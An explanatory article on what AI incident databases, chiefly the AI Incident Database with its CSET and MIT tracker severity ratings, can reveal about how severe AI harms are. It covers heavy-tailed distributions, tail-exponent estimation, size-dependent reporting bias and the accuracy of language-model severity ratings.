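# What AI incident databases can show about how severe AI harms are

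## Severity distributions, heavy tails and missing reports

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or contributed to harm. The entries range from a chatbot's false statement about a named person to a fatal collision with a self-driving car. Several organisations keep such databases, which together hold well over a thousand events. One is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which its editors build from news reports and submissions. People mostly use these databases to find out what kinds of failure occur, but the records are also evidence about how large the harms are and how the total harm is distributed across events.

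How much an incident database can show about the total harm from AI depends on how severe the worst incidents can be. If no incident could cost more than $100,000, a thousand records of ordinary failures would contain most of the information about the total, and one missing event could change it only slightly. But if a single event can cost a billion dollars, it does as much damage as ten thousand incidents at that limit, and a database with many records may still lack the few that account for most of the harm. A safety team that fixed the most common failures would then reduce the number of incidents but might leave most of the harm in place. Which case applies to AI depends on the shape of the severity distribution, which people who study insurance claims, wars and natural disasters have long found hard to measure in their own fields.

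### Frequency, severity and the unit of counting

Frequency is the number of incidents in a period. Severity is the size of the harm one incident does, measured in deaths, money or people affected. Expected total harm is frequency multiplied by mean severity, though some severity distributions have no mean. Frequency depends on exposure, which is the amount of AI use in which something could go wrong, such as miles driven or tasks run. If exposure doubles, the number of incidents may double while the severity of the typical incident and of the worst one in a thousand stays the same. A rising count is therefore weak evidence that incidents are becoming more severe.

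Insurers model the number of claims and their size separately, and they focus on the largest claims because those make up most of the total payout. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) gives the example of marine liability, where the largest losses vary so widely that the loss distribution may not have a finite mean.

Measuring severity requires deciding what counts as one incident. An incident may have many reports, each a single news article or submission, and one report may also cover many incidents. Iraq Body Count, a project that has compiled civilian deaths in Iraq since 2003 from press and other public sources, has an entry for 35 bodies found across Baghdad on 1 November 2006. The project matched this entry to 27 separate records in US military logs. Ball and Price, in *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*,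 doubt that the two sets of deaths coincide exactly, and they call such entries composites. Treating the entry as one incident doesn't change the number of deaths, but it places them all among the largest events, even though the logs record many small killings.

### Three kinds of tail

The severity distribution gives the share of incidents at each size of harm, and its tail covers the largest harms. Most of the discussion concerns three families of curves.

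If incident sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the probability that an incident exceeds size x is e^(−x/m). Each increase of m in x divides this probability by about 2.7. An event at least ten times the mean occurs about once in 22,000 incidents, and one at least a hundred times the mean practically never occurs.

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Such quantities arise when many independent factors multiply. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ (sigma), determines how widely the sizes spread. When σ is large, a few events can account for much of the total, though the mean is finite for every σ.

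A power law, or Pareto distribution, has the survival function

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α, for x at or above x_min.

Here x_min is the smallest size at which the law holds, and α (alpha) is the tail exponent. Each tenfold increase in size divides the share of larger events by 10^α, whether the increase runs from ten thousand dollars to a hundred thousand or from a hundred million to a billion. A lower α means a heavier tail. The mean equals α·x_min/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and is infinite when α is 1 or less. The variance is infinite up to α = 2. (Many papers quote the exponent of the density rather than of the survival function, which is higher by one. All the figures below are survival exponents.)

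A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential, and this covers both the lognormal and the power law. What a heavy tail does to the total depends on how heavy it is. For a power law with α above 1, the largest fraction p of incidents carries a share p^(1 − 1/α) of all harm, a formula that *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives for the distribution of wealth. For an exponential the corresponding share is p(1 − ln p). The results differ widely:

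| Severity distribution | Harm in the top 1% of incidents | Harm in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 46% | 32% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 14% |
| Exponential | 5.6% | 0.8% |

The power law with α = 3 puts less harm in its top 1% than the exponential does, because the exponential starts at zero and includes many negligible incidents, whereas every event under the power law does harm of at least x_min. Further into the tail, the power law has the larger share, as the last column shows. We therefore learn little from knowing only that a distribution is heavy-tailed. A database of ordinary incidents would still cover most of the harm if α were 3, but not if it were 1.2. Harm can also be concentrated without a power law, since a lognormal with σ of about 2.24 puts 46% of the harm in the top 1%, as the power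 law with α = 1.2 does.

Any finite list of losses has an average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average is unstable when the distribution's mean is infinite. Repeated samples will mostly have modest averages and occasionally a huge one, so the average of the losses so far is no guide to the next batch. The largest value also keeps growing as records accumulate, roughly in proportion to n^(1/α) for n events. At α = 1.2, a database that grows tenfold should see its largest incident grow about sevenfold, even if the underlying danger hasn't changed.

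Real harm has a ceiling, because populations and fortunes are finite. Albrecher and Beirlant describe two ways to model it. Truncation cuts the curve off at a maximum, such as a policy limit or the value of the buildings in an area. The 15 largest German flood losses from 1980 to 2013 bend away from the straight line of a power law, and the fitted maximum is 0.28% of the value of the building stock. Tempering makes the curve fall increasingly fast, for example by multiplying the survival function by e^(−βx). With a ceiling, the mean is always finite, but if α is below 1, the mean depends mainly on where the ceiling lies, which is hard to estimate from past events that stayed well below it.

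Exponents near 1 occur in several records of human harm. The marine liability losses have an α between roughly 0.9 and 1.25. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) reports 0.7 for the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980, measured in battle deaths per 10,000 people, and 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006. These values don't determine the exponent for AI incidents, but they show that exponents for real data on harm often fall between about 0.7 and 1.5, the range in which the answer changes most.

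### Estimating the exponent

The usual tool is the Hill estimator, named after a paper of 1975. An analyst first chooses a threshold u and discards every incident below it. For each of the k incidents that remain, the analyst divides the loss by u and takes the natural logarithm. The average of those logarithms, inverted, is the estimate:

α̂ = k / [ln(x_1/u) + ln(x_2/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)].

The estimator works because the logarithm of x/u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α when losses x above the threshold u follow a power law with tail exponent α. The average of these logarithms therefore estimates 1/α, and its reciprocal estimates α.

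In an invented example, five losses of $1.5, 2, 3, 6 and 20 million exceed a threshold of $1 million. The logarithms of the losses divided by the threshold are 0.41, 0.69, 1.10, 1.79 and 3.00. Their average is 1.40, and the estimate is one divided by that average, or 0.72. If the database had missed the largest loss, the estimate would have been 1.00. If it had recorded that loss at half its true size, the estimate would have been 0.80. Taking logarithms reduces the effect of errors in the size of a known event, but with so few events, omitting one can change the estimate substantially.

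The standard error of the estimate of α is about α divided by the square root of k, the number of tail events. With 25 tail events and an estimate of 1.0, it is 0.2, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to about 1.4. If α is 1.4, the mean is finite and the top 1% of incidents account for about 27% of the harm, but if α is 0.6, there is no finite mean. The share of incidents above the threshold that exceed it a thousandfold also varies widely, from about one in 16,000 if α is 1.4 to about one in 63 if α is 0.6. If the estimate were 1.2, an analyst would need about 140 tail events before the 95% interval excluded 1.

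Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026) observe in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* that overestimating α makes catastrophes look far rarer than they are, while underestimating it leads only to excess caution. The Hill estimator is also biased when the tail approaches a power law slowly, and depending on the distribution, this bias can make overestimates likely. They propose multiplying the estimate by a fixed factor below one. They prove that, among estimators that use the same top events and do not depend on the unit of measurement, none can guard as well against overestimation with less downward bias. Small samples require a large reduction. For 25 events from an exact power law, their formula implies that halving the estimate keeps the chance of overestimating α below 1%, but this would turn an estimate of 1.0 into 0.5, a value at which no mean exists.

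Two common mistakes can distort estimates of the tail exponent from incident records. The first is to draw a histogram on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line by least squares. Clauset and colleagues did this with 10,000 artificial data points whose true exponent was 1.5 and obtained values around 0.4 or 0.5, with misleadingly small error bars. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean, which these data did not have. The second mistake is to apply the formula for continuous quantities to whole numbers such as death counts, which are mostly small in AI incidents. On artificial whole-number data, again with a true exponent of 1.5 and a threshold of 1, the continuous formula gave about 3.5, which would make extreme events look much rarer than they are. Replacing the threshold u with u − ½ in the formula corrects most of this error once the threshold reaches about six, but an AI database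 has few fatal events that large.

All of these methods need numerical amounts. Labels such as "minor" or "severe" can't be converted to logarithms, and they rank harms without showing how much worse one is than another.

### Where the tail begins, and whether it is a power law

The analyst must choose the threshold u before applying the formula, and the choice can change the estimate. Setting u too low includes incidents that do not follow the power law, which distorts the average, while setting it too high leaves few events and increases the standard error. A traditional approach is to plot the estimate against the threshold and pick a value beyond which the line looks flat, but analysts can see flatness where they hope to find it.

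Clauset and colleagues choose the threshold by a rule instead of by eye. For every candidate threshold, they fit the exponent α and measure the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curve of the data and the fitted curve, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. They keep the threshold with the smallest gap. The rule worked well in a deliberately difficult test when there were about a thousand or more events above the true threshold. When the threshold is already known and only α has to be estimated, they suggest a minimum of about 50 events.

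Their terrorism data show how much uncertainty remains even in a large record. Of 9,101 attacks, 547 lay above the threshold of 12 deaths, but that count was uncertain by plus or minus 1,663, because a slightly lower threshold would include many more attacks. They put the error on the exponent at 0.2, whereas the simple formula gives 0.06 for 547 events. The uncertain threshold would explain the difference.

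The fitting procedure returns an exponent for any data, so a fitted exponent is not evidence that the tail is a power law. To test the fit, Clauset and colleagues generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, refit each one, and count how often the gap between the data and the fitted law is larger for the artificial data than for the real data. If this happens in 10% of cases or fewer, they reject the power law. The test is too lenient with small samples, since data sets of 100 events or fewer that the researchers drew from a lognormal or even an exponential distribution typically passed.

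The remaining step compares the power law directly with a rival, the lognormal. An analyst calculates how probable the observed losses are under the best-fitting version of each, then takes the logarithm of the power law's probability divided by the lognormal's. A positive value favours the power law and a negative one the lognormal, provided the value is further from zero than chance would produce. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets from many fields and found 17 consistent with a power law, but they found the evidence truly convincing in only one, the frequency of words in a novel. They could rule out the lognormal in only one of the 24. For both wars and terrorism, the comparison was inconclusive.

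The choice between a power law and a lognormal hardly matters within the range of the data, so a decision-maker who wants to know whether past harm was concentrated can leave it open. It matters when extrapolating to events larger than any recorded. The two curves mentioned above both put 46% of the harm in the top 1%, but an event a million times the median size occurs about once in 30 million incidents under the power law with α = 1.2 and about once in 3 billion under the lognormal. A thousand recorded incidents would be too few to distinguish the two curves.

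### What missing reports do to the curve

Everything so far assumes that the recorded incidents are a fair sample of those that happened. Let f(x) be the true density of severity, meaning the relative frequency of incidents of size x, and let r(x) be the reporting probability, the chance that an incident of size x enters the database. The density of recorded incidents is then

g(x) = r(x)·f(x) / C,

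where C is a constant that makes the total equal one. If r is the same at every size, it cancels and g equals f. A database that misses 99% of incidents at random therefore understates the frequency a hundredfold and still gives the right severity distribution. The damage comes from reporting that depends on size.

Suppose the probability that an incident is reported rises with its size x as x^β. If true sizes follow a power law with exponent α, their density falls as x^(−α−1). Multiplying the two gives a recorded density that falls as x^(−(α−β)−1), which is a power law with exponent α − β. With β = 0.5, a true exponent of 1.5 becomes a recorded exponent of 1.0. An analyst using the recorded exponent would conclude that the mean is infinite, when in fact it is finite and the top 1% of incidents account for 22% of the harm. A goodness-of-fit test would not detect the error, because the recorded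 data do follow a power law. More data from the same source would make the estimate of α − β more precise but would not separate α from β.

The probability that an incident is reported cannot exceed one, so it must stop rising with severity at some point, and above that point the records follow the true exponent. However, a database may have too few records that large to reveal the exponent. If the database catches 1% of incidents at the threshold and β is 0.5, reporting becomes complete at 10,000 times the threshold. With a true α of 1.5, only about one record in 15,000 lies beyond that size, so a database of about a thousand records would probably contain none.

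The effect of severity on reporting can be measured in Iraq, where leaked military logs provide a second list to compare with a press-based one. Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, checked 2,409 log records of fatal events against the Iraq Body Count database. They found likely matches for 17.4% of the events with one death and 94.1% of those with 20 or more. Only 488 of the records had a likely match, but these accounted for 46% of the deaths. Iraq Body Count's own comparison, *Iraq War Logs* (2010), reports a much weaker effect, with matches for about 73% of deaths in events that killed one or two people and over 95% in events that killed ten or more.

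Much of the disagreement comes from composite entries, such as the 35 bodies in Baghdad. Ball and Price think that Carpenter and colleagues probably missed some matches, and that Iraq Body Count matched individual killings to such entries too freely. Iraq Body Count's side rejects that conclusion, though it agrees that larger events are more likely to appear. Ball and Price add that single killings averaged 2.8 sources and events with 15 or more victims averaged 12.5, which makes it plausible that many small events had none. They do not calculate the missing number from these counts because journalists follow one another's stories, so the sources are not independent.

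A rough calculation from the end points gives a β of about 0.55 for the match rates of Carpenter and colleagues and about 0.1 for Iraq Body Count's. If a database had a recorded exponent of 1.0, a β of 0.55 would make the true exponent about 1.55, and the top 1% of events would hold about a fifth of the harm. With a β of 0.1, the true exponent would be about 1.1 and the top 1% would hold about two thirds. A disagreement about how to match records is enough to produce this difference, even without sampling error. Coverage of AI failures may not resemble coverage of a war, so neither value of β can be assumed to apply to AI incidents. The military logs are also incomplete. Iraq Body Count estimates that they lack some 27,000 civilian deaths that the press-based database contains.

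Reporting may instead be complete above some size. Both comparisons in Iraq come close to this for the largest events. An analyst who sets the threshold above that size gets the right exponent but discards most of the sample. Proportions calculated from the whole database are still wrong. Suppose that α is 1.5 and that a database holds every incident above ten times x_min but only 17% of those below. The larger incidents then make up about 3% of all incidents but about 16% of those in the database. The analyst also has to establish where reporting becomes complete. A bend in the recorded curve doesn't prove that it happens there, because the true curve may bend at the same point.

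Journalists seek out large events, but the organisation that suffered or caused one may prefer to conceal it, and for some harms no one else knows. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyber-attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders later discovered, and found that managers disclosed the milder ones and withheld the more severe. Such concealment makes β, in the notation above, negative and the recorded exponent too high, an error that Gösgens and colleagues call dangerous. With β = −0.5, a true exponent of 1.0 looks like 1.5, so a distribution with no finite mean appears to be one in which the top 1% of events account for 22% of the harm. If the chance of disclosure falls exponentially with size, the recorded curve looks almost identical to a tempered power law, and an analyst could mistake the effect of concealment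 for a natural limit on harm.

Whether an event is reported also depends on more than its size. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage of a disaster is strongly related to the number of deaths, but also heavily skewed towards earthquakes, accidents and wildfires and away from floods, droughts and extreme heat or cold. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, examined about 5,000 natural disasters and found that American relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, which they attribute to the loss of press coverage. A database that pools several kinds of harm over several years therefore mixes many different functions r(x), and a change in the mix can look like a change in severity.

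The latest years of an incident database are also incomplete, as they are in insurance records. Insurers keep separate categories for claims that have occurred but that nobody has yet reported, and for claims whose final cost is still open. Albrecher and Beirlant note that liability and catastrophe claims can take decades to settle, and until then the amount paid is only a lower bound. In incident databases, the problem is likely to be worst for large cases that end in court.

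Correcting for any of this requires information from outside the database: a second list of the same events, a legal duty to report events above a stated size, or a model of the reporting process like those researchers have fitted to bank losses. An analyst who has an outside estimate of β can add it to the recorded exponent. The result then carries the uncertainty in β as well as the Hill estimator's standard error of α/√k.

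## The AI Incident Database and its severity ratings

Estimating a tail exponent requires the size of each incident's harm, in dollars, deaths or people affected. The AIID holds news articles, court filings and short summaries, but its incident form has no field for the size of the harm. Two outside groups have added severity ratings. Staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rated about a hundred incidents by hand. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) publish the MIT tracker, which uses a language model to rate nearly all the incidents in the AIID. Anyone who wants a severity distribution from the AIID has to start from these ratings or extract the amounts from the reports.

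### How an event becomes an incident

Members of the public and specialists submit reports, and an editor decides whether each one describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the harm, whether there was actual harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts. To judge whether the system helped cause the harm, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system need not be the main cause. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

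A near miss qualifies if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice, editors can record the attempt. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, editors usually leave the event out, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. Hazards that have not yet led to an event go into a separate category called issues. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this category after reports that failed the entry criteria had piled up in the review queue.

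The AIID's threshold for harm is low. A court filing that a lawyer had to correct or an unjustified account suspension can qualify. A chatbot outage that thousands of users complain about does not qualify unless someone documents a serious consequence. The database therefore tends to leave out small losses spread over many users and include those with a named victim and a newspaper story, so its count of minor incidents is a poor guide to how many minor harms AI causes.

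Editors attach later articles, lawsuits and regulators' findings about the same event to the existing incident, even when these include new victims or corrected figures. They can record a separate event as a variant of an earlier incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. They may create one incident for a whole coordinated campaign, such as an influence operation, and another for a part of it that has its own date, victim or consequence. In that case, an analyst who added up harm across the database would count some of it twice.

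The opposite problem arises when one entry covers many harmful events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes vehicle accidents that journalists and investigators report as a group, without the details editors would need to separate them. Incident 711, for example, concerns a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, is also a single incident, although editors could have treated the harm to each family separately. As with the composite entries in the Iraq Body Count, the choice of what counts as one incident changes how much harm appears in the tail of the severity distribution.

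### Unknown harm and late entries

Editors often do not know how much harm an incident did. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that exists but is not public from information that no one can recover, for instance when the operator kept no logs. The number of people harmed can fall into either group. They acknowledge that the AIID's core editing method did not explicitly address this uncertainty and left it to researchers who add their own classifications. One such classification scheme covers the technical causes of failures and marks each finding as known or potential. However, only 188 incidents had these labels in 2024, and the labels do not cover the size of the harm.

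Under the current guide, editors should use words such as "allegedly" in titles and explain disputed dates or attributions in a note. If a harmed person's identity is unknown, the editor enters a class, such as scam victims, but there is no equivalent for a loss of unknown size. A fraud with an undisclosed loss of $5 million therefore looks much like one with an undisclosed loss of $500, and anyone who later rates their severity has to guess or choose the lowest level.

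In September 2026, the newest incident on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697, and its report was number 7977. These numbers slightly overstate the totals because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. They imply between four and five reports per incident. In June 2025 the highest incident number was 1116, so editors created about a third of the entries over the next fifteen months.

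The database listed 233 incidents for 2024 and either 346 or 362 for 2025, depending on the date of the count, an increase of 48% or 55%. The totals change because editors date each incident by when it happened and keep adding old ones. In September 2026, they added an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich, which the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT, and the case of a Kansas police officer whose arrest a local station had reported in October 2022. The 2024 total is therefore probably out of date too, and a fair comparison would count each year's incidents after the same delay.

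According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the tracker, incidents involving systems that generate video, voice or images have risen sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of those reported. Journalists cover a celebrity deepfake differently from an error in a hospital, so the probability that an incident is reported has likely changed as the mix of incidents has changed.

### CSET's scales

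CSET's early scale had five levels, from negligible to critical. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed the results. The counts below come from the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, with the definitions shortened.

| Level | Harm that occurred or, above negligible, nearly occurred | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | 46 |
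| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | People injured but not killed, or interests or liberties materially affected | 12 |
| Severe | A few people killed or gravely injured, or significant disruption in a region or country | 6 |
| Critical | Many people killed, or serious disruption in a country or worldwide | No count shown |
| Unclear | | 16 |

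These counts add up to 99, but other fields on the same page add up to 100, so there may be one critical incident. The skewed distribution, with 46 negligible and 6 severe cases, does not show how much harm was done, because a car that nearly killed someone should get the same rating as a car that did. CSET marked 15 of the 100 incidents as near misses and could not tell whether another 44 were. The ratings also seem to depart from their definitions. Eight of the 100 incidents involved a death, which by definition makes an incident severe or critical, but at most seven have either rating, so at least one fatal incident must have a lower rating or none.

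The later version of CSET's scheme sorts harms mainly by kind. It separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as bias or a violation of privacy. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* explains that data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse. Annotators also record whether harm happened, nearly happened or could happen in future. By 2024 they had classified 214 of the more than 750 incidents then in the database. Many did not meet CSET's definition of AI harm, which requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and an affected person or organisation. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 21 of 28 incidents in transport and storage meet the definition, as do 59 of 82 in information and communication. CSET's work is useful for deciding which incidents to include in an analysis, but it does not give the amounts of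 harm needed to estimate the tail of the severity distribution.

### The MIT tracker's five levels

The MIT tracker rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in every category of harm. Simon Mylius, who built the tracker, adapted its original ten categories from CSET's work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. The next table gives the numerical criteria that MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the project, used in a survey asking experts how likely each level of harm was by 2030. MIT FutureTech credits the scale to CSET and Mylius, but the tracker's cut-offs may differ from these in places.

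| Level | Direct financial loss | Physical harm | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Under $10,000 | None or minor injuries | No breach, or a contained one of basic data |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 deaths | Up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million people |
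| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | More than 1 million deaths | Global loss of privacy |

The financial scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The levels for physical harm span very uneven ranges. One death and 99 deaths are both level 3, while level 4 covers about a hundred to a million deaths and includes the entry for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Other categories mostly use verbal criteria, such as "systemic discrimination", instead of numbers. Mylius does not claim that a level means the same amount of harm in different categories, so an analyst cannot pool a level 3 for privacy with a level 3 for deaths.

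Level 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type, so in the financial column it mixes small losses with zero losses and missing data. A fraud that cost $8,000, a racist chatbot reply that cost nothing and a scam whose proceeds nobody disclosed can all be rated Level 1. This matters more because most incidents have that rating.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the two steps in which the language model works. It first reads all the reports on an incident, writes a summary, lists the harms by category and classifies the type of risk. It then rates the severity of each harm from that structured list alone. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision, so that a person can trace how a mistake arose. But if the model overlooks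 or misstates a harm in the first step, it can't correct the error in the second, because it no longer has the original reports.

### How accurate the ratings are

In April 2025, Mylius reported that spot checks suggested about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from what a human would give. Some differed by much more, in several cases because the reports were thin or contradicted one another. The model and the human disagreed more often in categories that depend on wording than in those with quantities. The 20% figure applies to an older 0-to-10 scale. The AI Incident Tracker (2025) switched to five levels with tighter definitions that June and reclassified every incident. A one-point error now covers a much larger part of the scale, though the clearer criteria may have made errors less common.

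The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other. The published support for this is a pilot in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated the severity of ten incidents in ten harm categories, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus, and the team compared eight language models' ratings with it.

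The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. The two reviewers reached 0.31 on severity, which is usually interpreted as "fair" agreement. Several models did at least as well against the consensus. A model can therefore match an expert and still be unreliable, because experts who read the same articles disagree about how bad the harm was. However, 0.31 may understate how well the reviewers agreed, because kappa can be low even when most ratings match if nearly all of them are 1 and chance agreement is therefore high.

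The comparison also favours the models somewhat, because their ratings were checked against a consensus that two people had discussed, while the human benchmark checked one person's first ratings against another's. A fairer benchmark would compare each reviewer's first ratings with a consensus that other people had reached. The pilot's small size is a bigger limitation for anyone studying the most severe harms. Ten incidents drawn at random from the tracker would have only about a 6% chance of including one that the model had rated 5 for direct financial harm, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about errors at the top of the scale. The team plans a larger study and intends to reclassify the database with a better model.

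### Ten incidents at the top level

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents exported from the tracker on 10 June 2026. Each incident had ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in ten categories. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 and 10 were at level 5.

Level 5 is so rare that a small error rate can greatly change its count. If the model wrongly placed 1% of the other 1,488 incidents at level 5, it would add about 15, more than the 10 recorded. An error rate of 0.7% could produce all ten even if none were real. Errors in the other direction could not offset this, because at most ten real cases could be wrongly moved out of the level. The pilot suggests that keeping errors below 1% would be hard, since even the most consistent model gave the same answer on repeated runs only 94% of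 the time, averaged over all the classifications. Most of its changes may have been between neighbouring levels, but the published averages do not show how many moved an incident into level 5.

The thresholds are another reason to doubt the ten ratings. If level 5 begins at $100 billion, these incidents together caused at least $1 trillion in direct losses. Even if it begins at $10 billion, where level 4 ends, they caused at least $100 billion. Perhaps the tracker uses lower cut-offs than the survey did, or the model counted a drop in a company's share price, or a loss that someone only alleged or feared, as direct harm. Someone could settle this in an afternoon by reading the ten entries and the justifications stored with them. Until then, it is better to treat the ten incidents as cases to check than as evidence of catastrophic losses.

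### Estimating an exponent from rating levels

No one appears to have published a fit of a power law or any other tail to AI incident data. The Hill estimator needs amounts, but rating levels can take their place if each level starts at a known sum. Let x4 and x5 be the losses at which levels 4 and 5 begin, and let N4+ and N5+ be the numbers of incidents at or above those levels. Under a power law, the share of the incidents above x4 that also exceed x5 is (x4/x5)^α. Setting this equal to N5+/N4+ and taking logarithms gives

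α̂ = ln(N4+/N5+) / ln(x5/x4).

Giudici and colleagues do not report the number of incidents at level 4, so take an invented total of 40 at levels 4 and 5 together, of which 10 are at level 5. Let level 4 start at $100 million and level 5 at $10 billion. The estimate is ln 4 / ln 100, or 1.39/4.61, which is 0.30. With level 5 starting at $100 billion, it would be 0.20. The standard error is approximately

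√(1/N5+ − 1/N4+) / ln(x5/x4),

which is 0.06 in the first case. This looks precise, but it reflects only the chance variation in how many incidents reach level 5.

A few wrong ratings have a larger effect. If another 15 incidents from the lower levels receive a 5 by mistake, the counts become 55 and 25 and the estimate falls to 0.17. If nine of the original ten belong at level 4, only one remains at level 5 and the estimate rises to 0.80. If all ten are mistakes, the formula gives no estimate. The formula also assumes that a single power law holds from $100 million upwards, that the recorded losses are final and that incidents at both levels had the same chance of entering the database. Reporting that depends on size distorts this estimate just as it distorts an estimate based on exact amounts.

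The published counts allow a rough estimate of the exponent over a wider range. At most 332 incidents have a rating of 2 or more for direct financial harm, which means losses of at least $10,000 on the survey's scale. With 10 of them at $10 billion or more, the estimate is ln 33.2 / ln 1,000,000, or 0.25. This is far below the 0.7 that Clauset and colleagues found for the intensity of wars. With an exponent of 0.7, we would expect about 0.02 of the 332 incidents to exceed $10 billion. If AI losses really had an exponent of 0.25, the consequences would have been visible outside the AIID, so faulty ratings or different cut-offs are a much more likely explanation than an extremely heavy tail.

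Even perfect severity ratings would provide much less information than loss amounts. Most levels on the financial scale span a factor of 100. If α is 1, each level should have a hundredth as many incidents at or above it as the level before. If α is 1.2, the ratio is about 1 in 250. Few databases would have enough incidents near the top to distinguish between these values of α. When α is 1, matching the standard error from 25 exact losses with only two levels a factor of 100 apart would take about 117 events above the lower threshold. Even that number is optimistic, because only about one of those events would be expected above the upper threshold. Database editors could improve the estimate more by recording amounts such as "$3 million" than by using a better language model to choose ratings such as "substantial".

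### The Lorenz zonoid study

Giudici and colleagues use a different approach that avoids assigning dollar values to the levels. They start from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a population shares its income. The Gini index summarises the curve in one number, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has nearly all of it. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once, in this case direct, indirect and inferred harm.

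A reader might expect the resulting index to show whether a few incidents account for most of the harm. But the units that Giudici and colleagues compare are the five rating levels. For each category of harm, they make a table with one row per level and one column per pathway (direct, indirect and inferred), and fill it with numbers of incidents. Their index then measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the levels. The relative distance-Gini is

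R = (1 / (2dn²)) · Σ_i Σ_j √( Σ_s ((a_is − a_js) / ā_s)² ),

where n is the number of levels (5), d is the number of pathways (3), a_is is the number of incidents at level i on pathway s, and ā_s is the average count per level on that pathway.

Environmental harm has the highest score in the study, 0.4612, because the model rated it negligible in almost every incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reports that only one incident has a direct environmental rating above 1. If every incident were at level 1 on all three pathways, the score would be 0.462. After division by the column averages, the first row of the table would read 5, 5, 5 and the other four rows would contain only zeros. The distance between the first row and any other would be √75, or 8.66. The double sum counts this distance eight times, which gives 69.3, and dividing by 2 × 3 × 25 = 150 gives 0.462.

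The index does not use the order of the levels either. If every environmental incident were rated level 5, catastrophic, the score would again be 0.462. A category with half its incidents negligible and half catastrophic would score 0.346, lower than any category in the study.

Giudici and colleagues also calculate a simpler score, AIH, which does use the order of the levels and rises as incidents move to higher ones. They define it as the area under a curve through the cumulative shares of incidents. If straight lines connect the points, the area equals the average rating plus one half, all divided by six, so each step between levels counts equally, which they had wanted to avoid. An average rating of 1 gives 0.25, which matches their environmental figure. The table compares this score for direct harm with their two concentration indices, one based on distances and the other on volumes.

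| Category of harm | AIH, direct harm | Relative distance-Gini | Normalised volume-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 0.4612 | 0.6584 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 0.4592 | 0.6557 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 0.4500 | 0.6428 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 0.4377 | 0.6258 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 0.4196 | 0.6001 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 0.3870 | 0.5538 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 0.3909 | 0.5423 |
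| Privacy | 0.3112 | 0.3784 | 0.5374 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 0.3701 | 0.5250 |
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 0.3592 | 0.4985 |

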